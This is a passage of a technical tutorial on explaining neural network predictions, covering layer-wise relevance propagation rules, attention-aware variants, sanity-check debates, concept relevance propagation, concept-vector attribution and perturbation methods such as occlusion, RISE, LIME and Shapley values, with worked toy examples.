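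In practice, analysts mix rules. To explain a classification of "rooster", Samek and colleagues used the ε-rule in the two fully connected layers and the α1β0-rule in the convolutional layers below, and the map highlighted the bird's head and comb. Two LRP maps can be computed quite differently, so a published map should come with a list of its rules. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many failures of attribution methods to unstated choices of this kind.

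Positive relevance need not be specific to the concept, either. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) describes a toy network in which one unit strongly supports two classes and another supports only one of them. The positive-only rule ranks the shared unit first, even though it does not help to tell the classes apart. Similarly, a round outline could dominate the maps for both "wheel" and "plate".

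Their remedy is to start with negative relevance at the rival classes. If the network gives the target class a probability of 0.7 and two rivals 0.2 and 0.1, the starting values are 0.21, −0.14 and −0.07. These are the rates at which the target's probability changes with each class score. The resulting map shows why the network favours the target class over the others, rather than why the target's score is high. A single concept detector has no built-in rivals, so the analyst would have to choose some.

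### Products, normalization and attention

These rules divide relevance among the terms of a sum, but transformers, the networks behind most language models, also multiply quantities that both depend on the input. For the product xy with x = 2 and y = 3, gradient times input gives each factor 6, for a total of 12, although the output is 6. The half-rule divides the relevance equally, giving each factor 3.

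Attention contains products of this kind. For each token, an attention layer computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. An attention score is the scaled dot product of one token's query with another token's key. The softmax function turns a token's attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer's output for that token is the weighted average of the values.

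Normalization layers cause a different problem. They divide a vector by a measure of its own size, so doubling every entry leaves the output almost unchanged. As a result, gradient times input adds up to nearly zero across such a layer, however large the output is. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, identified attention and normalization as the main reasons why gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, list a set of rules that includes their solutions:

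- **Normalization:** treat the divisor as a constant.
- **Smooth activation functions:** GELU and SiLU multiply their input by an S-shaped function of that input. Treat the S-shaped factor as a constant, so that all the relevance passes to the input.
- **Attention:** treat the attention weights as constants, so that only the values receive relevance.
- **Gates:** where the network multiplies two branches, use the half-rule.

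With these factors held fixed, each operation is linear and an ordinary gradient pass computes the relevance. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use the rules to approximate activation patching. Older results may rest on a less complete method. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through the feed-forward blocks between them.

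Freezing the attention weights leaves out why the model attended to one token rather than another. Suppose a detector finds the concept "wheel" at the word "it" in "The truck lost a wheel, and it rolled away", because attention copied information from the word "wheel". With frozen weights, propagation can assign relevance to "wheel" for the copied value. But the query and key that made "it" attend to "wheel" instead of "truck" receive no relevance, and neither does anything that affected the score only through them.

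### Propagating through softmax

AttnLRP, from Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, sends relevance through the attention weights as well. It first divides the relevance of each product of a weight and a value equally between the two. It then passes the weights' relevance through softmax. If u_i is an attention score, p_i the weight that softmax computes from it, and R(p_i) that weight's relevance, the rule is

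R(u_i) = u_i × (R(p_i) − p_i × Σ_k R(p_k))

An attention score receives relevance only to the extent that its weight has more or less than a proportionate share of the relevance. AttnLRP then divides the score's relevance equally between the query and the key.

For example, suppose two tokens have attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and values of 5 and 0. The output is 4, which we also take as its relevance. With frozen attention, the first value receives all 4. AttnLRP splits it equally between the first value and the first weight, 2 each. These weights could come from attention scores of 1.39 and 0, in which case the first score receives 1.39 × (2 − 0.8 × 2) = 0.55, or about 0.28 each for the query and the key. The remaining 1.45 of the weight's relevance is absorbed by a constant term.

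Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by arguing that softmax has something like a bias, since it gives every token an equal weight even when all the attention scores are zero. They also found that forcing the total to add up can be worse than allowing the loss. Some earlier rules gave nonzero relevance to scores of zero, and the next step then divided by a number close to zero. In one example, a question about a passage on Mount Everest, two such rules produced relevances with magnitudes as large as 10¹⁵, compared with −4 to 4 for AttnLRP and frozen attention.

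The faithfulness test replaced tokens or image regions in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area indicates more faithful relevance scores. On LLaMa 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 2.50 on film reviews and 10.93 on predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, compared with 1.72 and 7.85 for frozen attention. In an image transformer, the softmax rule mattered much less than the rule for the linear layers. Changing the linear-layer rule from the ε-rule to the γ-rule raised frozen attention's score from 2.53 to 6.06, while AttnLRP with the γ-rule scored 6.19.

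Freezing attention did better in a different test. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) removed one feature at a time from the inputs of BERT, a smaller language model, and compared the changes in its output with the relevances. Frozen attention agreed with these changes better than AttnLRP did, mainly because of the middle and late layers. In earlier layers, AttnLRP's rule could be the better choice. Neither result refutes the other, because the tests measure different things. This one removes a single feature at a time, while the other removes more and more of the input.

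You et al. also show that when relevance is divided equally at each product, the result depends on how the network groups the factors. Let y = x1 × x2 × x3, with values of 2, 3 and 4, so that y = 24. If the network computes (x1 × x2) × x3, the relevances are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes x1 × (x2 × x3), they are 12, 6 and 6. The function and its gradient are the same in both cases, and removing any one factor lowers the output by 24. These three changes add up to 72, so they do not divide up the score, but they do not depend on the grouping.

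Both kinds of transformer rule may also omit a source. *Revisiting LRP* points out that existing rules ignore positional encoding, the information about where each token is in the sequence, and that this omission breaks conservation.

### Do the maps depend on the whole network?

A map that explains a score should change if the network computes that score differently. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing trained weights with random ones, either in a single layer or in more and more layers, and comparing the new maps with the original. According to Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, the method that Adebayo and colleagues reported as failing was guided backpropagation. This method resembles the gradient but discards negative signals at every ReLU during the backward pass, and it is not an LRP rule.

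Sixt and colleagues extended the criticism to LRP with a proof about the α1β0-rule. Each backward step under this rule multiplies the relevances by a matrix of non-negative fractions. Multiplying many such matrices pulls the result towards a single direction, whatever relevances the pass started with.

A layer with two units shows the effect. Suppose that at every step, the first unit sends 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit sends 40% to the first and 60% to the second. One concept starts with all its relevance on the first unit, and another with all of it on the second. After one step, the first unit below has 70% of the relevance for one concept and 40% for the other. After two steps the figures are 61% and 52%, and after five they are 57.2% and 57.0%. The two relevance maps are then practically the same, even though the concepts started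 on different units.

The proof applies to an infinite sequence of layers under certain conditions, so Sixt and colleagues also measured how fast this happens in real networks. They started the backward pass from pairs of random relevance vectors and compared the resulting directions. In a network of only six layers, the median cosine similarity under the α1β0-rule exceeded 0.999999, where 1 means identical directions. In the 16-layer image classifier VGG-16, the rule produced almost indistinguishable maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on a photograph containing both animals.

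The 0-rule retains negative fractions and did not show this convergence, as expected from its equality with gradient times input. The α2β1-rule also has negative fractions, but its results still converged. The α5β4-rule's results converged less in VGG-16 but considerably in ResNet-50, a deeper network. Using the 0-rule in the fully connected layers and an αβ-rule below them made VGG-16's maps respond to randomized weights, but mostly in the brightness of regions rather than the details inside them. This combination did not solve the problem in ResNet-50.

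The tests did not include the γ-rule. The proof doesn't apply to it directly, because the γ-rule keeps the negative sign of opposing contributions, but a large γ makes it nearly the same as the α1β0-rule. The evidence also doesn't cover the transformer rules, since all three networks were convolutional.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom also developed LRP, object to ranking attribution methods by how much their maps change when the top layers are randomized. They note that a map of pure noise would score extremely well, because two noisy maps have little in common. The test can therefore reward the noise in gradient maps. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) similarly suggest that randomizing weights makes the network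 less smooth and its gradients noisier.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when upper layers are randomized. If the untouched lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, randomizing the layers above them cannot make the score depend on it. Strong activations also tend to remain important. If two groups of units are equally large and every activation in one is at least ten times as large as any in the other, then by their theorem the chance that random weights let the weaker group contribute more to a positive total is at most about 3%. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations around a layer unchanged, randomizing that layer may hardly alter the output. Binder and colleagues found this in ResNet-34, where the class scores before and after randomization were clearly correlated.

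These objections arose from a conflict with the results of another test, in which Binder and colleagues replaced image regions with blurred copies, starting with the regions that each method ranked highest. Replacing the regions chosen by guided backpropagation and several LRP variants lowered the class score more than replacing those chosen by the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. This is evidence that the maps find important regions, though the altered images may be unlike anything in the training data. The results of the randomization test also depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed the test on these images.

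Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the map at all. Their objections do not answer the proof about the α1β0-rule, which needs no random weights and no measure of similarity between images. Good results in the blurring test do not answer it either, because on a photograph with one main object, a map can highlight the right region without depending on which class it is supposed to explain. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps as showing the input information that the network uses, not a score for each input. This interpretation fits both results.

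To check a wheel detector's map, the analyst can trace an unrelated concept from the same layer, using the same rules and photograph. If the two maps match, the wheel map shows what the layers below respond to in general, so the analyst cannot attribute its bright regions to the wheel concept in particular.

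## How can relevance be traced through one concept at a time?

The relevance of −1 that x2 received for the wheel score is a total over two routes, one through the spoke detector and one through the outline detector. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) separates such routes by letting relevance through one concept at a time. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, developed it as an extension of LRP, mainly for networks in which single channels act as concept detectors. (Achtibat also led the later work on AttnLRP.)

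### Masking the backward pass

An ordinary LRP pass already contains a mask. To explain the class "dog", the analyst starts with the score for "dog" and sets the starting relevance of every other class to zero. CRP repeats this step inside the network. At a chosen layer, the analyst keeps the relevance of one channel, sets the rest to zero and continues downward. The basic LRP step becomes

R(i from j) = (z_ij / z_j) × m_j × R_j

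where m_j is 1 if unit j belongs to a channel the analyst has kept, and 0 otherwise. In a convolutional layer, the mask keeps the channel at every position in the image. If the analyst keeps several channels in one layer, relevance can pass through any of them. If the analyst sets masks in several layers, relevance has to pass through a kept channel in each. Layers without a mask work as before, and so do the various LRP rules.

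In the small network, the spoke and outline detectors each have a relevance of 2. Keeping only the spoke detector gives the inputs relevances of (4, −2, 0), and keeping only the outline detector gives them (0, 1, 1). The relevance of x2, which is −1, is therefore the sum of −2 through the spoke detector and 1 through the outline detector.

The two maps add up to the ordinary one, (4, −1, 1). This holds for any layer that no connection skips, because each LRP step is linear in the relevance it passes down. The analyst can therefore measure a channel's contribution by summing its map over all pixels. The brightest part of the ordinary map doesn't always come from the channel with the largest sum. In an example from Achtibat and colleagues, the ordinary map for "dog" is brightest at the eye, but a fur channel contributes more to the score than an eye channel. The eye's relevance falls on a few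 pixels, while the fur's is spread over the whole animal.

For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary map highlights the head. The channel maps locate a red spot and black eyes on the head and two dotted textures on the body. One of the dotted textures contributes the most. Achtibat and colleagues create a "concept atlas" by dividing the image into small regions and colouring each one by the channel with the most relevance there. The red-spot channel ranks second in part of the tail, where the bird has a red stripe.

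To test whether relevance ranks channels well, they set filters to zero in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which has 512 filters. Over 250 images, removing the 14 most relevant filters was enough on average to lower the output by 85%, and removing 20 lowered it by 95%. When they removed the least relevant filters first, the output fell that far only once a handful were left. This is good evidence for the ranking of channels, but it does not test the heatmaps made by tracing relevance through the layers below them.

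The heatmaps require more caution because Achtibat and colleagues used the α1β0-rule in most convolutional layers, and Sixt and colleagues proved that maps made with this rule converge whatever relevance they start from. A convolution only connects nearby positions, so a channel's map should still show roughly where the channel was active and relevant. But two channels active at the same place could have nearly the same map even if they respond to different details. In one example that Achtibat and colleagues call hard to interpret, four of the five most relevant channels for a koala have maps that highlight its face, and the maps don't show whether the channels detect fur, eyes or something else.

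### Where a concept is detected and where it is used

CRP can start from the class score, as above, and keep only the chosen channel. The map then shows which pixels affected the score through that channel. CRP can also start from the channel's own activations, in which case the map shows which pixels made the channel respond, regardless of how the network uses that response.

The last row of the table uses a rival score, r = h2 − h1, which could stand for "plate". A round outline raises this score, and spokes lower it.

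| Start of the pass | Kept | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel score, 4 | Everything | 4 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Wheel score, 4 | Spoke detector | 4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wheel score, 4 | Outline detector | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Spoke detector's own score, 1 | Everything | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival score, 1 | Spoke detector | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

For a single unit, the maps differ only by the factor R_j / a_j, which is 2 for the wheel score and −1 for the rival. The input x1 is always evidence for spokes, but it counts against a plate. In a channel, the factor can vary between positions, so the maps can also differ in shape. For example, if a photograph shows a car and a bicycle, a wheel channel may be active on the wheels of both. The map of the channel's own activations would then include all the wheels, while the map for "car" through the same channel could leave out the bicycle's.

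Achtibat and colleagues found a real case of reversed signs in four filters that respond to buttons. Their activation maps look much alike on a photograph of a remote control. But for the class "remote control", the two filters for round buttons have positive relevance, the filter for keyboard keys has negative relevance, and the fourth has none. For the class "laptop computer" on a photograph of a laptop, the signs are almost exactly reversed.

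### Examples chosen by relevance

Channels are not labeled, so people usually infer what a channel detects from the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues propose Relevance Maximization, which instead selects the images in which the channel has the most relevance for the class.

The two choices can differ because a strong activation may have no effect further up. Suppose the inputs to the small network were (5, 6, 1). Then x1 would be more than twice as high as before, but x2 would be even higher, so the spoke detector would output zero and x1 would have no relevance. An analyst choosing typical examples of x1 by activation would still pick this image over the original.

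One VGG-16 channel responds to cars and to coarse patterns. Its strongest activations come from brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes. Its top three classes by relevance are alligator, limousine and crocodile, so the network seems to use the channel's response to patterns mainly for reptile skin. The channel ranks 27th in its layer, with 0.8% of the relevance, on the image that activates it most, an ambulance, but second, with 5.1%, on the image where it is most relevant, an alligator.

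Relevance-based examples also depended less on how the analyst combined a channel's values across positions. For one channel, the sum of the activations selected sea scenes, while the maximum selected mostly the legs of long-haired dogs. With relevance, both the sum and the maximum selected sea scenes. But relevance is proportional to the class score, which biases the method towards images that the network classifies confidently. Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both activation-based and relevance-based examples.

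### Breaking a concept into earlier concepts

The same pass can explain a concept in terms of earlier concepts. The analyst keeps only one channel's relevance, passes it down one layer and adds up what each lower channel receives over all positions. The lower channels with the largest totals become the next nodes of a graph. To go another layer down, the analyst needs a separate pass for each of these nodes, with a mask at both layers, because a single pass would mix their relevance together again.

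Unless the analyst uses a positive-only rule, the width of an edge in such a graph can exceed the relevance of the node it comes from, as with the spoke detector and x1 in the small network.

Achtibat and colleagues draw such a graph for a VGG-16 channel they call "animal on branch", using a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird. The channel's main sources one layer down include channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. For a leopard, a channel named "animal in dry grassland" draws mostly on vegetation and partly on a dotted texture. The edges are shares of one score for one image, unlike the sensitivities in CHAIN, so a different photograph of a bee-eater could give a different graph. The researchers named the channels based on their reading of the examples.

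### A watermark shared by several classes

CRP was most useful where the relevance fell on something nobody had thought to label. Achtibat and colleagues examined a photograph of a safe with a faint watermark across the middle. The ordinary relevance map for their network, a version of VGG-16, highlighted a horizontal band there. They found the channels responsible by summing each channel's relevance map over the watermark alone. Judged by the images that activated them most, the top channels detected thin white strokes such as whiskers and spider webs. The images in which those channels were most relevant showed mostly written characters.

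They then set the 20 most relevant filters in this region to zero, one after another. The network became less confident, but the filters were not decisive for recognising the safe, so the picture must have contained other evidence. In a picture of a man in swimming trunks standing in water, by contrast, most of the relevant channels detected skin, hair and water, and setting the skin channels to zero quickly lowered the score for "swimming trunks".

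Next they started from one of the watermark filters, number 361, and looked for the classes in which it had the most relevance. These included whistle, mop, screw, mosquito net and can opener, whose training images contained similar watermarks. But the filter also helped the network recognize spider webs, and pumas by their whiskers. Deleting it would remove a shortcut from some classes and real evidence from others, so Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting the network class by class.

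Researchers ran a more direct test on a network that classifies skin lesions, in which CRP had pointed to a channel for colourful plasters (band-aids). They copied activations from the plaster in one image into 160 images without plasters, and the score for a benign kind of mole rose. In 25 other images, they replaced the plaster's activations with those of bare skin, and the score fell. These changes showed that the network used the plasters, after the heatmap had suggested where to look.

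### Whether people can use the maps

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether CRP helps people spot a shortcut. They trained one network on images in which only 30 classes had a thick black border, so the border helped to identify those classes. They trained a second network on images that all had the border, so it did not help to tell classes apart. Cropping the border from the test images lowered the first network's class score by 31.2% on average and the second's by 0.3%. The researchers therefore knew that the first network relied on the border and the second barely did, and could check people's answers against this.

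The researchers recruited 125 people online, 25 for each of five methods, showed each person 14 explanations, and asked whether the border had affected the prediction. Besides CRP, the methods included Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the gradients and activations of a late layer.

| Method | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not | Overall accuracy | Self-rated clarity |
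|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1% | 72.6% | 80.9% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% | 63.7% | 64.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% | 51.7% | 70.7% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. People who saw ordinary LRP maps reached 56.6%, although LRP and CRP use the same kind of backward pass. The participants' impressions were misleading. Those who saw integrated gradients explanations were the most confident and the least accurate, and those who saw CRP explanations rated them the least clear.

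The difference in accuracy is large, but we cannot tell from the study which part of CRP caused it. The CRP group saw four channel maps, cropped example images and a short written label for each concept. A program suggested the labels, and the researchers edited them where they thought it necessary. A label that mentioned a border or frame could have given away the answer without the maps. The participants also had only one artifact to look for and knew which it was, which is easier than finding an unexpected shortcut, as in the watermark case.

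Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025), in *LLEXICORP*, add explanations to the written labels. They give the example images for each channel to the language model GPT-4o, which names the pattern the images share, explains how it relates to the photograph and the predicted class, and writes a summary. For a photograph of a lizard that VGG-16 classified as an American chameleon, the summary attributes 40.62% to a concept called "lizards", 21.29% to green leaves or stems, and smaller shares to features such as scaly skin.

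The five percentages in the summary add up to exactly 100, so they are shares among the five selected channels, not shares of the class score. For comparison, in one of Achtibat and colleagues' examples, the most relevant channel for a cat had only 5.8% of the total relevance in its layer.

The text can also make a doubtful label sound reasonable. For a photograph of a cheeseburger, the language model named one channel after wooden sticks arranged in parallel. The heatmap highlighted the French fries, and the explanation was that fries look like sticks and often come with cheeseburgers. That may be right, but nobody tested it by removing the fries from the image. Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to rate the texts for quality and helpfulness, but these ratings don't measure whether the texts accurately describe what the network does.

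### From channels to concept vectors

A mask selects a channel, which is not always the same as selecting a concept. The channel for cars and coarse patterns passes on relevance from both, and its map carries a single label. Achtibat and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing examples separately for each class. One filter's examples for strawberries, ambulances and hens show that it detects red. This doesn't separate the concepts if both contribute to the same class or appear in the same photograph. (The SAE features introduced earlier are an attempt to find directions that each carry one concept.)

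The opposite problem is a concept spread over many channels. CRP can keep a group of channels, but someone has to find the group, and every channel in it counts fully. Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, use a concept vector instead. Their method, global-to-local Concept Attribution (glCA), runs LRP from the output down to the concept's layer, projects the relevance there onto the CAV, and continues to the input:

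R_CAV = R · v

Here R contains the relevances of the layer's channels and v is the CAV. If v is 1 for one channel and 0 for all others, the result is CRP's mask, so CRP is a special case.

The dot product is a single number, while the rest of the pass needs a relevance for every channel. One way to read the formula is that each channel's relevance is multiplied by its weight in the CAV, and the products add up to R · v. In the small network, R is (2, 2). With the tilted spokes vector (0.8, 0.6), the spoke detector keeps 1.6 and the outline detector 1.2. The inputs then receive (3.2, −1, 0.6), which adds up to 2.8 instead of 4. (A strict geometric projection would leave the detectors with 2.24 and 1.68, and a total of 3.92.)

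Conservation therefore fails at the projection. Motzkus and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it reasonable, because the projection is supposed to filter out everything unrelated to the concept. CRP also discards relevance, but whatever it discards from one channel's map appears in another's, so the maps still add up to the whole. Concept vectors can overlap, so their maps can add up to more than the score. With (0.8, 0.6) for spokes and (0, 1) for the outline, the weighted maps total 2.8 and 2, which add up to 4.8, while the score is 4. Under this reading, doubling the length of a CAV would also double its map. A concept's total is therefore not its share of the score, although totals for one fixed vector can be compared between images.

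Motzkus and colleagues applied glCA to two object detectors, networks that draw a box around each object and classify it. They compared ordinary CAVs with two other kinds of vector. PatCAV uses the correlation between activations and concept labels, which makes it less sensitive to noise. Net2Vec learns a weight for each filter so that the weighted activations mark out the concept's area in the image.

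Their localization test measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside the concept's labelled area. Net2Vec did best for most concepts in its best layer, as expected of a method trained on such areas. PatCAV did worse in most layers but best for "plant". For CAVs, the classifier's accuracy did not predict how well the map was localized, so a wheel CAV can be accurate and still have its relevance fall on the road.

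In the deletion test, Motzkus and colleagues removed pixels in order of their glCA relevance and recorded the class score of a detected object. The score fell faster than when they removed random pixels. PatCAV did particularly well, and they suggest this may be because its maps include more of the surroundings and the rest of the object. If so, a map can score better partly by being less specific to the concept. The share of relevance along the concept vector also fell as they removed pixels, but this is weaker evidence because they had chosen the pixels by that same relevance.

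When images were sorted by how much of the relevance lay along the wheel vector, neighboring images showed wheels of similar size and orientation, on similar vehicles. The vector might represent a medium-sized bicycle wheel seen from the side but miss the small wheels of an office chair. A faint wheel map can therefore mean that the network made little use of the wheel, or that the wheel was unlike the ones the vector represents.

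Finally, they traced detections of people through vectors for other objects. The maps for "person" through "surfboard" had clear positive relevance on the surfboard, and they found the same for skis and stop signs. Motzkus and colleagues conclude that the detector uses these objects as evidence for a person. The maps alone don't establish this, because they show only the relevance along the surfboard vector, and the surfboard could stand out even if it contributed very little to the detection. Measuring its contribution requires changing the surfboard or its representation and observing the score for "person".

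### Context in segmentation and detection

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues carried out this kind of test in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*. They extended CRP to object detectors and segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. Ordinary heatmaps are often uninformative for these networks because they resemble the predicted box or outline. For a detection, the backward pass starts from the class score of one box. For a segmentation, it starts from the scores of all the pixels the network assigned to the class, or of a region the analyst selects.

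They first compared ways of ranking channels. In each network, they set channels to zero in order of importance and measured how far the output fell. Higher values are better, and only values in the same column are comparable.

| Ranking | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, ε-rule | 4.54 | 3.25 | 2.43 | 1.42 |
| LRP, γ-rule | 4.51 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 1.34 |
| LRP, α1β0-rule | 4.24 | 2.52 | 1.89 | 1.23 |
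| Grad-CAM | 4.41 | 3.79 | 1.81 | 1.11 |
| Gradient | 4.45 | 3.66 | 1.81 | 1.10 |
| Activation | 2.83 | 2.10 | 1.49 | 0.82 |

Activation did worst in all four networks. A photograph can contain many objects, and a channel may be strongly active because of one unrelated to the detection. The ε-rule was best in three networks, and the α1β0-rule was the weakest of the LRP rules in all of them. However, the ε-rule's relevances varied more between images of the same class, which makes them harder to interpret. Dreyer and colleagues consider the γ-rule a good compromise.

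They then gave each channel a context score, the fraction of its positive relevance that falls outside the object's box or outline. A score near 1 means the channel contributes to the detection mainly through the background. The score depends on the class as well as the channel. For example, one channel in YOLOv6 responds to a wavy texture, which can be part of a bird's feathers or the water around a boat.

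To check these scores, they replaced the background with noise, grey or a random colour and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. The context scores from CRP heatmaps correlated with these changes at 0.69, compared with 0.65 for scores based on activation maps and 0.25 for Grad-CAM. Activation maps ranked the channels almost as well as CRP but greatly overestimated how much the channels used the background. The check is limited because it measures the change in a channel's relevance, not in the detector's output.

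Dreyer and colleagues' tests on individual objects do measure the output. Using CRP, they found that YOLOv6 used dog features in the background to detect frisbees. When they edited the dog out of one photograph, the network no longer detected the frisbee. They also set the dog channels to zero without changing the photographs. This lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in photographs with a dog and had no significant effect in those without one. The effect may have been smaller than that of editing the photograph because other channels also carried information about the dog, or because the edit changed more than the dog.

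They ran the same channel test on surfboards and people. Removing the person channels affected surfboard detection more than removing the surfboard channels affected person detection. This is probably because 97% of surfboards in the training data appear with a person, but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard. In some photographs, setting three background channels to zero was enough to make the network miss the surfboard.

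## What is learned by removing or replacing parts of the evidence?

When Dreyer and colleagues edited a dog out of a photograph, the detector no longer found the frisbee. Perturbation methods use such tests to score each part of an input or each unit of a layer. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 such methods differ in just three choices: how to remove something, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the measurements.

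### Hiding one part at a time

The simplest method, occlusion, covers one part p of the input with a baseline value and measures how far the score falls:

O_p = s(x) − s(x with p replaced)

The analyst must run the model once on the original input and once on each covered version. In *RISE*, for example, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) moved a 64-pixel square across 224-pixel images in steps of 8 pixels, which gives 21 × 21 = 441 positions.

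In the small network, with zero as the baseline:

- Without x1, the input is (0, 1, 1). The spoke detector switches off and the score falls by 2, to 2.
- Without x2, the input is (2, 0, 1). The score rises by 1, to 5.
- Without x3, the input is (2, 1, 0). The score falls by 1, to 3.

The result, (2, −1, 1), equals the gradient, but for x1 this is a coincidence. The gradient for x1 is 2 per unit and x1 drops by two units, so the score would fall by 4 if the rate stayed constant. It falls by only 2 because the spoke detector reaches zero halfway through the drop. The three numbers add up to 2, but the method does not guarantee that they add up to the score.

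Occlusion can explain a concept score as easily as an output, and the two explanations can differ for the same image. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over images and recorded both the class probability and the total activation of the late channel that responded most strongly. In a photograph of a car, that channel responded to the text on the car, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel.

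The size of the patch limits what occlusion can find. *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2023) hides one quarter of an image at a time and records the concept activations. This takes only four covered versions of the image but locates the evidence very roughly. Small patches locate the evidence more precisely, but may leave enough of a wheel visible for a wheel detector to recognise it.

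### Hiding random combinations

Petsiuk and colleagues' own method, RISE, hides many regions at once. It multiplies the image by a random mask that keeps some regions and darkens the rest, runs the network, and repeats this N times. The importance of a pixel is the average score over the masks that keep it:

I(pixel) = (1 / (N × p)) Σ_k s(x ⊙ M_k) × M_k(pixel)

Here x ⊙ M_k is the image under mask k, M_k(pixel) is 1 if the mask keeps the pixel and 0 if it hides it, and p is the chance of keeping a pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. Each mask starts as a 7 × 7 grid of random cells, which they enlarge with soft edges and shift by a random amount. Masking every pixel independently would require far more samples, and scattered pixel changes can make the score vary erratically.

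The small network has only eight possible masks, so we can run them all.

| Inputs kept | Spoke detector | Outline detector | Wheel score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x1, x2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| x1, x3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| x2, x3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The RISE values are (4, 2.5, 3). The value for x2 equals the average score over all eight masks, so keeping x2 makes no difference on average. RISE values are therefore useful for comparing pixels, but they are not shares of the score.

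### Fitting a linear model to the results

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, also runs the network on randomly altered copies of the input. It then fits a simple model g that predicts the score from a list of which parts are present. For images, the parts are patches of similar pixels, and LIME replaces the absent ones with grey. The fit minimises

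Σ_z π(z) × (s(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The weight π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original, and Ω(g) penalises complexity. In practice g is linear and uses at most K parts, and its coefficients are the attributions.

The slopes depend on the choice of weights. If all eight versions of the small input count equally, the slopes are (3, 0, 1), and the fitted model predicts 4.5 for the full input, although the true score is 4. If the weights strongly favour copies with only one part missing, the slopes approach the occlusion result, (2, −1, 1).

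The analyst chooses the number of runs. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 samples in their text experiments, and explaining one prediction of an Inception image network took them about ten minutes in 2016. A new random sample can give different slopes, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in fitting these models. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that no list of present and absent patches can explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

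### Averaging over every order

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. To apply them here, we let the inputs arrive one at a time, note how much each arrival changes the score, and average over all possible orders. If v(S) is the score with only the inputs in S present, and there are d inputs, the value for input i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

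where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

We can compute the small network's Shapley values from the eight scores in the table. The input x1 adds 4 to the score in the three orders where it arrives before x2 and 2 in the three where it arrives after x2, so its average is 3. The input x2 adds 1 when it arrives before x1 and subtracts 1 when it arrives after, so its average is 0. The input x3 always adds 1. The Shapley values are therefore (3, 0, 1), which add up to 4.

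x2 affects the network's output even though its attribution is zero. When x1 is absent, the spoke detector is already off, so x2 only helps the outline. When x1 is present, x2 suppresses the spokes more than it helps the outline.

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum | What the numbers mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | Fall in the score when one input becomes zero |
| RISE, all eight masks | 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 9.5 | Average score when the input is kept |
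| LIME, equal weights | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Slopes of the best linear fit |
| Shapley values | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Average change when the input arrives |

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, prove that among attributions of this additive form, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The attributions must add up to the difference between the score and its starting value, a missing input must receive zero, and an input's share must not shrink when a change to the model increases that input's effect in every combination. The proof takes v(S) as given, so it doesn't specify how to represent an absent input.

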